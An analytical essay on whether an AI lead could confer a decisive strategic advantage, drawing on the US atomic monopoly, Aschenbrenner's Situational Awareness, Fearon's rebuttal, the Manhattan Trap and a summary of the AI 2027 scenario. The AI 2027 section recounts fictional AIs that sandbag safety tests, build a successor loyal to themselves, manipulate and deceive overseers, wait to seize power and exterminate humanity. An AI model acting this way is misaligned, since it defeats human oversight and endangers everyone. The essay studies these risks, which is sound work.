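The CIA had estimated that the Soviets could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most likely have one by mid-1953. The first Soviet test came about ten months before the earlier date and almost four years before the later one. The agency repeated both dates in a report of 20 September, three weeks after the test. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years, partly because he believed he had secured most of the world's good uranium ore. Two of the project's scientific leaders, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in 1944 that a capable country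 could catch up in three or four years. But as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out, the test surprised even those whose predictions had been basically right.

### The Baruch Plan

Truman's government offered to give up the monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the mining of uranium, and would license the harmless ones. Its inspectors could enter any country. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

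The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with every state renouncing atomic weapons and destroying its stocks within three months, before the details of control were settled. His government also refused to give up the veto, which protected it in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. Inspection would have opened a closed country to outsiders and exposed the Soviet bomb programme. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council over the Soviet veto.

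Baruch had adapted an earlier report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who thought his insistence on punishments that no country could veto would make agreement harder. They were probably right, but it isn't clear that gentler terms would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme as soon as the war ended and told his scientists that the bomb would "remove the great danger from us". Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to stop at once, while the Americans kept their bombs until the controls were in place. Even after that, only the Americans would have had experience of building a bomb.

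### Calls to threaten or to strike

Some people thought the United States should impose control while it still could. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would not let any potential enemy build atomic weapons, and would destroy the weapons-making capacity of any enemy that tried. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war, attacking now for fear of being weaker later, became widespread in American military planning. Its supporters were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first.

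The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued after the war that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. He was proposing an ultimatum rather than a surprise attack, though it could still have led to war. When newspapers reported a speech of his in November 1948 as a call to attack, he protested, and he later denied ever having supported a preventive war. In a 1959 BBC interview, he said that he had supported one and did not regret it. He had expected the Soviets to give way, but he accepted that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

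The evidence about the mathematician John von Neumann is thinner. A passage quoted in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, describes him as a strong supporter of preventive war in 1948, when he began advising the RAND Corporation, a military research organisation. He was sure that Soviet spies already had many details of the bomb's design. His best-known remark, a question about why the bombing should wait until tomorrow if it could happen today, comes from a 1957 magazine obituary. Writers usually date it to about 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

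The US government had several reasons not to strike the Soviet Union first. Few senior officials thought the Soviets would start a war deliberately, so waiting did not seem reckless. In May 1948 Truman asked for a war plan without atomic bombs, partly because he doubted that the public would allow their use for aggressive purposes. That September he told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to order another atomic attack, but that he would do so if necessary. NSC-68, a strategy paper of April 1950, argued against striking first because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

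### Was the advantage decisive?

A participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the United States probably had a decisive advantage and "didn't push it", though he asks to hear from someone who knows the history better. A reader in Grace's group similarly thought the Americans could have hit Soviet cities with their first few bombs and built more while the Soviets were off balance.

The stockpile figures alone do not disprove this, because the United States built that stockpile in peacetime. In August 1945 the Manhattan Project expected to produce about three bombs a month. At that rate the United States would have made about 66 by mid-1947, instead of 13. But the shortage of parts and the trouble at Hanford were real technical obstacles, and 66 bombs would still have been far short of four hundred.

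Another reader in the group replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge amount of territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. He expected that losing a few cities would only have given Stalin a reason to take the rest of Europe. The war planners broadly agreed with him about Europe. They were preparing for a long war, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they could have dictated terms.

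Soviet leaders were more afraid of the bomb than they admitted. Stalin said in public that atomic bombs frightened only people with weak nerves, but in private he worried that even a few could destroy Moscow. He still blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. But he was cautious enough to leave the air routes open and not jam the radar that the Western airlift depended on, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes part of this caution to the bomb, but concedes that there is little direct evidence that it was a factor in Soviet decisions about Berlin. The historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviets more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because they feared looking weak. If so, they might have refused to give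 in to the threat that Russell recommended.

The American monopoly almost certainly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage before 1949. It might have been enough to stop the Soviet bomb programme, but American planners lacked detailed information about targets. The size of the arsenal mattered more than the monopoly, and the American position improved in some ways after the monopoly ended. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs, five times as many as in 1949.

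Values and politics did hold the US government back, but it never had an easy victory available. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence for how a government would behave if it could disarm its rivals easily, which is the case Bostrom worries about.

### What carries over to AI

The monopoly supports two of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reasons for doubting that an AI lead would be decisive. The bombs were of little use without aircraft, trained crews and maps, and the Red Army's ability to seize Western Europe gave the Soviet Union a way to retaliate. The United States also misjudged its own strength and Soviet progress, despite having strong reasons to get both right. Groves's mistake about uranium suggests that controlling a scarce input, such as advanced computer chips, may not preserve a lead.

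Theft would probably help an AI rival more than it helped the Soviets. They were delayed after 1945 mainly by the need to build an industry that could make plutonium, whereas a country that stole a trained AI system would need only suitable computers. The leader could multiply its advantage just as easily, because copying software does not require scarce castings or a crew of 39. A rival's progress would be harder to detect, because training an AI system does not release radioactive dust as a nuclear test does.

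An AI lead might also take far less bloodshed to use than atomic bombs, as Bostrom's discussion of cost suggests, and fewer people. Grace remarks that even if the United States could have dominated the world in the 1940s, any small group within the project would have found it hard to do so. Groves and his scientists could not have flown the bombers or occupied a country by themselves. The leaders of an AI project might be able to have their own systems do much of that work.

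## A government project to win the race: Aschenbrenner's scenario

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running a project to build superintelligence, similar to the Manhattan Project, by 2027 or 2028, and he wants it to beat China. He made this forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, by his account because he had asked outside experts to comment on a document about safety research. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, recounts that he then founded an investment fund for AGI, which he launched alongside the essays.

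### From automated research to superintelligence

The scenario starts when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that this work is easier to automate than most science because it all happens on a computer. Researchers read papers, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results. He thought AI could match the best people at this by the end of 2027. He estimated that there would then be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred researchers at a leading company in 2024.

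Aschenbrenner expects that once automated researchers also work faster than people, their total effort will be about a million times greater, but algorithmic progress will be only about ten times faster (a research multiplier of 10). He estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. Ten years of such progress would cut it by a factor of 100,000. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student.

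Most of the million-fold increase is lost because the automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than the humans had. Aschenbrenner thinks they could still get ten times as much out of each chip by testing more ideas at small scale, checking their code for longer before running it and learning to predict which experiments will fail. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would save a factor of three to ten on most projects. He also allows a year or two for automating the hardest parts of a researcher's job. That puts the tenfold speed-up in about 2028 and superintelligence at the end of the decade.

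The objection Aschenbrenner finds most compelling comes from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of machine learning academics do not contribute more to progress at the leading companies. Academics have far fewer chips, which may be the whole explanation. If so, chips matter more than researchers, and 100 million new researchers sharing the same chips might fall well short of a tenfold speed-up.

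### What a lead would be worth in a war

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. He illustrates the advantage this could give the leading country with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

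If the military made ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would produce a gap of 20 to 30 years. A one-year lead would produce a gap of only ten years, and a two-month lead less than two. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of mere months might be enough relies instead on the speed of the takeoff. Before rebuilding its own army, the leader might use a far better AI system to hack an enemy's forces or to threaten enemy officials with small drones.

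The coalition in 1991 also had large numbers of advanced weapons, and it had bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. A project that had just invented better weapons would still have to build them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do this, and the economy to grow by tens of per cent a year. But at 30% a year, an economy grows by only about 69% in two years, which would not be enough to overwhelm a rival of similar size. He allows up to a decade for the gap in output to become overwhelming.

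### The Project

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the United States was well ahead in algorithms. He expected this advantage to be worth as much as having data centres 10 or even 100 times larger within a few years, but he didn't expect it to last. In a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so it could build the data centres. It could also steal the algorithms, because he thought someone could explain their key ideas in an hour-long call. The lead therefore depended on keeping secrets, and he believed no private company could keep them from a determined state.

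This is one reason he expects the government to step in. In *IV. The Project*, he compares its likely behaviour to the start of the Covid pandemic, when American officials dismissed the danger and then shut down the country within weeks. He expects a similar reversal when, for example, AI helps a novice make a biological weapon or officials discover Chinese spies in the leading companies. He also expects the response to be late and clumsy, as it was in the Manhattan Project. After Einstein's letter, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get $6,000 for his research. In 1941 a British report concluded that a bomb was inevitable, and an American committee ignored it for months.

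Aschenbrenner calls the result "The Project". He thinks the government's relationship with the companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, through a joint venture that also includes the big cloud-computing firms, rather than a simple seizure. The companies would merge their efforts "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Under this soft nationalisation, the companies might keep their shareholders, but the government would be in command, and they would go back to developing civilian products once the danger had passed. Aschenbrenner points out that even this would give private firms an unusually large role in such a weapon, since American firms make parts for nuclear bombs but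 are not allowed to possess a finished one.

Aschenbrenner says he would almost never recommend so much government involvement in an industry. But he does not think a chief executive should command the most powerful weapon in the world, and he wants someone to have the authority to delay a training run for three months if the safety tests are ambiguous. He presents The Project mainly as a prediction, and he is not confident that the government would run it well.

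In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on course. The political forecasts had done much worse. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and there was no coalition of democracies, although some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

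### How the coalition would use its lead

Aschenbrenner wants a close alliance to build superintelligence and a much wider group of countries to share its benefits. He models the alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without both governments' consent. He would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips, and other NATO members for their industry. Countries outside the alliance, including dictatorships, would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would not build their own.

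The longer its lead, the more carefully the alliance can proceed. Aschenbrenner expects that with a lead of two months, the United States would race through the intelligence explosion without stopping. With two years, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in Chinese affairs. He thinks China would accept because it would have no better option.

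China would have good reason to doubt the promise, because it would come from a country that would soon be able to disarm it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it was in less danger and could still overrun Western Europe. If the United States waited until its victory was certain, it would also give China more time to attack the data centres. Aschenbrenner sees both problems. He expects strong incentives to strike first and writes that anyone with this much power would find it hard to resist using it. The allies might restrain the United States, but China would have to rely on them to do so.

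### Who shares the view

On 19 November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for this recommendation "threadbare". Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka publicly recommended the essays.

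Aschenbrenner's reasoning is one version of what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters believe that AI will take over AI research and put the leader too far ahead for anyone to catch up. They expect the leader to use this advantage to build weapons that can neutralise every opponent cheaply. They also believe that the builders of superintelligence will be able to control it. The paper contrasts them with people who expect humanity to lose control, and with others who think AI will replace much human labour without overturning the balance of power.

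In the doctrine as they describe it, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow once AI does the research. Kokotajlo's correction of his own argument applies here too, since a gap in capability can grow without the gap in time growing. The doctrine therefore works only if the leader does something decisive before the follower reaches the same point.

The AI company Anthropic takes a similar view of the competition with China. In *2028* (May 2026), it argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and that little time is left to settle who will be ahead. The paper describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has a commanding lead. In the other, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, authoritarian governments set the rules for AI.

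Anthropic expects computing power to decide between them, which is why it wants to keep advanced chips from China. Aschenbrenner was less sure this would work. He thought China could probably make good enough chips in large numbers within a few years, and he worried more about stolen algorithms. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it stands to gain from the controls it recommends. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of taking its beliefs about China on faith and ignoring evidence against them.

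### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner's scenario depends on whether superintelligence could stop a nuclear power from retaliating, because China and Russia, unlike Iraq in 1991, have nuclear weapons. According to Pimpale, retaliation requires someone alive and willing to order it, enough surviving weapons to carry it out, and an attacker who cares about the damage. An advantage is decisive only if it leaves at least one of these requirements unmet.

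Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably do this without significant casualties on the attacker's side. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a nuclear power could defeat each method with countermeasures, even without advanced AI of its own.

Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive by being hard to find. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate even the quietest submarines, and swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage weapons on land. Fearon replies that the attacker would have to find and destroy everything at almost the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation that nobody could test.

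A small error rate would ruin such an attack. Suppose a country has 100 weapons it could retaliate with, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time, and a surviving weapon could still destroy one of the attacker's cities. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others like it. But a single software fault could also spoil the whole attack, and the attacker might not discover it beforehand, whereas LeMay learned in a rehearsal how badly his bombers would miss.

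The defender can make the search harder with decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer. If the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

A missile defence would have to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner's example is an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, 99% of which the defenders intercepted. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities. He expects robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon thinks an opponent could respond with more decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably, or could deliver its bombs by sea or smuggle them in. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo,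 apparently in part because of American missile defences.

A cyber attack on command systems might stop a government from giving the order to retaliate. The effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Nuclear forces already keep many of their systems disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon proposes disconnecting more of them and using codes printed on paper. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

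Many of these countermeasures take time. A government might tighten its networks within months, but a new kind of missile takes years, during which the leader in Aschenbrenner's scenario could make decades of progress. Fearon concedes that delays could matter, but the attacker would face them too. Besides the factories that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention, a new weapon needs trained units and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. The attacker also needs to be nearly certain of success, so the defender only has to keep the outcome in doubt. Aschenbrenner's claim that it would be "no contest" therefore seems much too strong for a lead of months. The claim would be harder to dismiss with a lead of several years and automated factories.

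If deterrence holds, enormous economic growth would not let the leading country conquer a nuclear rival. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. He accepts that the first country to use very advanced AI well in battle might still take territory that a nuclear opponent did not consider vital.

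His argument is less reassuring about war started by mistake. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might be quick to launch its own weapons in a crisis.

### The Manhattan trap

Fearon doubts that winning the race would give a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that it would and argue that this makes the race self-defeating. People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. But if China's government understands it too, it has a strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds, even at the risk of a limited war.

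The United States could escape this danger if China did not realise how important superintelligence was, but that contradicts the assumption that governments understand this. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would probably be too large to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States could not count on winning.

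Even if the United States avoided a war, it could lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grow too fast for other states to keep up, and that losing control is most likely during such rapid growth. If the project kept control, the few people in charge of it would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

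They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather that nobody raced and races only if it expects the other to. The solution is an agreement that each side can verify. Their claim about what states prefer goes further than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, where joint restraint ranks no higher than racing alone.

Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would be unstable. Cold War arms control worked because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a state could gain decisive power by cheating for that long. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and that verification has worked before under those conditions. This is the weakest part of their case,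 because the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to ordinary customers. According to an earlier chapter of the Perry World House volume, outward signs alone probably couldn't show whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work, but special chips combined with checks on software are more promising.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also holds only if rivals are sure enough of the danger to risk a war. A government might think a decisive advantage likely enough to join the race but not likely enough to bomb another nuclear power. In that case, racing would be less dangerous than the argument implies, though still dangerous.

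Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and they warned against provoking it. In a RAND study, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race.

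### One Western project or several

A government that wants to stay ahead of China could still leave the work to competing companies. Merging the companies would make some problems easier to handle and worsen others.

The usual argument for a merger is security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set one up, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. While several companies are close to the frontier, spies can target the one with the worst security. A single project would be easier to guard, but it would hold every company's secrets in one place, and foreign agencies would concentrate on it. The Manhattan Project was a single government project too, and Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union despite Army security at Los Alamos.

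A merger would also end the race among the American companies. Suppose that the leading company is three months ahead of its closest American rival and a year ahead of China. If it stops for more than three months to make its systems safe, the other American company overtakes it. A merged project could stop for almost a year without losing its lead. It could also use all the companies' chips, which might lengthen that lead. However, China would easily recognise that a national superintelligence programme was not ordinary business, and it might respond with a programme of its own.

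Concentration of power is the strongest argument against a merger. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company is the greater danger, because its chief executive might be able to overthrow the government. He notes that the chief executive would not need his staff to cooperate, since AI would have replaced most of them by then. He trusts the government more because laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's main officials. But a president with obedient AI systems might not need the generals' cooperation either. Aschenbrenner himself warns elsewhere in the essays that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup.

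Competing companies would give the government and the public an alternative if one of them abused its position, but only as long as no company pulled far ahead. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would by default concentrate power in one country or even one company. If one company did pull far ahead, the government could no longer choose to rely on several projects, and would have to decide whether to leave the only project that mattered under its chief executive's control.

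## AI 2027: one company, its government and a small committee

In *AI 2027*, the US government has to decide in the autumn of 2027 whether to leave the leading project under its chief executive's control. It sets up a joint committee of company leaders and government officials rather than seizing the company, and one of the committee's votes determines whether humanity survives.

### How the authors wrote it

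The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In 2021 he had written a rougher scenario that correctly predicted, among other things, American export controls on AI chips. For AI 2027, he and his colleagues started from the present and repeatedly wrote up what they thought would happen in the next few months until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

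AI 2027 has two endings. In the first, the race continues and humanity dies. The second, written later, branches off in October 2027 and shows what the paper considers the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that point. AI 2027 recommends neither. It considers the story up to the end of 2026 better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends. From 2027, AI-driven research changes those trends, and the paper estimates that events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

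### Fewer months behind, but further behind

AI 2027 calls the leading company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that is good at AI research. The company's research multiplier rises slowly at first and then very quickly, while the public sees only some of its systems.

| Date | Best system inside OpenBrain | Best OpenBrain system the public can use | Research multiplier |
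|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | 50 |

China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, more than a year before the United States sets up its committee. Over the following year, the best Chinese researchers join a collective led by the company DeepCent, with a huge new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain when this begins and catches up mainly by theft. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers copy Agent-2 in under two hours, taking about 4% of the file from each of roughly 25 servers.

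By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and a multiplier of 25, meaning it makes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress each month. DeepCent is two months behind, with 10% of the computing power and a multiplier of 10. At those rates, the gap in algorithmic progress grows by 15 months every month. The gap in overall progress grows by about half as much, since algorithms account for half of progress.

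OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, so DeepCent in August is roughly two months behind. In those two months OpenBrain made between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, perhaps about 35. In mid-2026 DeepCent was six months behind, but that lag amounted to only about nine months of ordinary progress because OpenBrain's multiplier was then around 1.5. DeepCent has cut its lag by two thirds since mid-2026, but it is now about four times as far behind in algorithms.

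If DeepCent could keep repeating OpenBrain's acceleration, it would stay two months behind. AI 2027 predicts that it will fall further behind, because it has half OpenBrain's computing power, the United States has tightened its chip controls, and American investigators have caught its last spy in OpenBrain. In the race ending, it is three months behind by November.

The other American companies are further behind OpenBrain than China is. In July they release systems that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. They ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but by then the company has the President's support.

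### Who finds out

OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, partly because it is dangerous and partly because the company wants to use it for research. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that 200 employees and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do. The officials come from the White House and four executive agencies, and none are from Congress or the courts. Several people in the project are passing information to China. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because almost no one else could stop the company, and because the executive branch would probably find out anyway.

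The President sees an early version of Agent-3 at a briefing in May. Britain has an agreement to examine OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company takes "deployment" to mean release to customers, so the British government learns nothing. The White House waits until August to give its closest intelligence partners useful information and limited access to Agent-3. By then, China has known much more for months.

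In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini to the public. People know that something important has happened, but not that the company has a much better system. They learn about Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower gives an internal memo to the *New York Times*. The memo warns that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Allied governments then realise that the Americans had been showing them obsolete models.

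The government's security measures make a leak less likely. In May, it gives everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to get a security clearance. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety and might therefore become whistleblowers. One spy gets through the process and keeps reporting to Beijing until August, when the government catches the spy by wiretapping employees.

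### From a contract to a committee

The government gains control over OpenBrain gradually, starting with a defence contract. In late 2026 the Department of Defense begins to hire the company on a larger scale for cyber operations, data analysis and research. When officials see Agent-2 in February 2027, someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain. The President's advisers, who include technology executives, reply that this would ruin what makes the company valuable, and he adds only some security requirements. After the theft, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. OpenBrain never changes owner, but the government gains more control each time it amends the contract, which is a form of soft nationalisation.

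In August the White House also prepares in case China catches up. One plan is to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President emergency powers over industry, to take the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% (twice DeepCent's share) to 50% (five times DeepCent's share). Another plan is to bomb Chinese data centres.

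The October leak prompts the White House to intervene. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4 for OpenBrain, had found that Agent-4 did better on some safety tasks with random noise added to it, as though it had been deliberately holding back. Other tests suggested that it was thinking a lot about deception and taking over. None of this is proof, but the White House is also worried that a private company has become too powerful, so it expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea after staff protest.

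Safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. AI Futures Project notes that the people deciding would also personally lose a lot of power by slowing down. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so if the same ten people vote in both, only two of them vote differently.

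### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and the researchers don't notice. Agent-5 has access to the company's messages and is better at office politics than any person. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop it and makes sure none appears. China offers major concessions for a pause, but the President sees no reason to stop while he is winning.

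By December 2027, Cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress are consulting Agent-5 directly. It could perhaps carry out a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it waits. Officials keep their jobs and nearly always take its advice. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control of their future, although the news reports a booming economy and friendlier politics.

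In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each warn their own side's military about the other's weapons. Both governments create special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both AIs with Consensus-1, a system the two AIs design together. It is supposed to serve everyone but serves the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills most of humanity with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

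At the end of this story, the AI system that won the race for OpenBrain holds power, and no company or state does. Despite Agent-5's superiority, the AIs need two and a half years and a great deal of help from both governments before they can do without people. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about factories, although here the delay doesn't protect people because almost nobody uses it.

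### Why slowing down concentrates power

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, and the enlarged safety team questions isolated copies until they contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it is slower at research. In one month it makes only as much algorithmic progress as would ordinarily take 20 months, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By December, DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain.

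The President wants to keep the safer system and regain the lead, so in November he uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading US competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The heads of those companies accept token payments and don't sue, because they and many of their staff get places in the merged project.

An agreement with China could have made the merger unnecessary. Diplomats consider several, including a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the methods for checking compliance. Without an agreement, OpenBrain's American competitors have the only large supply of computers that the President can get quickly. The race ending has no merger because OpenBrain never gives up its lead. Slowing down concentrates power in this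 story because the government still wants to beat China.

OpenBrain's extra computing power gives it less of an advantage than one might expect. In August 2027, it had twice DeepCent's computing power and two and a half times its multiplier. In February 2028, it has five times the computing power, but its multiplier is 200 against DeepCent's 150, only a third higher, even though American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project. This is presumably partly because OpenBrain gives up some speed to have a system it can monitor, while DeepCent has settled for a safety method that slows it less but doesn't work. "AI 2027" describes estimates of this kind as highly uncertain.

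### What restrains the committee

After the merger, the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. A small group could secretly train the AI to obey them while it appeared to serve the company and the government. Some of those who could do this have scruples. Others worry that their accomplices or the AI itself would betray them, a worry similar to Bostrom's argument about a group of a hundred. A secret loyalty would also be harder to hide because people can now read the AI's reasoning.

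The committee adopts rules because its members distrust one another. All members must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and principles. An order from the whole committee overrides an order from any one leader. Members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the project's AI, so nobody can secretly ask it for help plotting against the others.

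These rules protect the committee's members from each other but do very little to protect anyone else from the committee. The members ask whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself, and whether the AI should serve all humans or just Americans, but they mostly put such questions off.

The committee can't postpone the 2028 presidential election. Safer-3, the most capable system at that point, could be the world's best campaign adviser, and the members support different candidates. They agree to give both major parties equal access. Some do so on principle, and all of them know that a colleague might go to the press. They also expect a backlash from Congress, the courts and the public if the committee picks the winner, so outside institutions still have some influence.

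The contest is uneven despite equal access, and the Vice President wins easily. He is well behind in March but five points ahead in September, after his government has made peace with China on terms that its AI negotiated. In May, the project releases a small version of a superintelligent system, Safer-4, with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President vaguely mentions a group of experts. His opponent wants Congress to be in control, and he replies that Congress would be too slow.

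In its summary, AI Futures Project calls this outcome a "Committee takeover" and is thankful that the committee mostly uses its power well, although the committee's rules do not ensure this.

### The deal with China's AI

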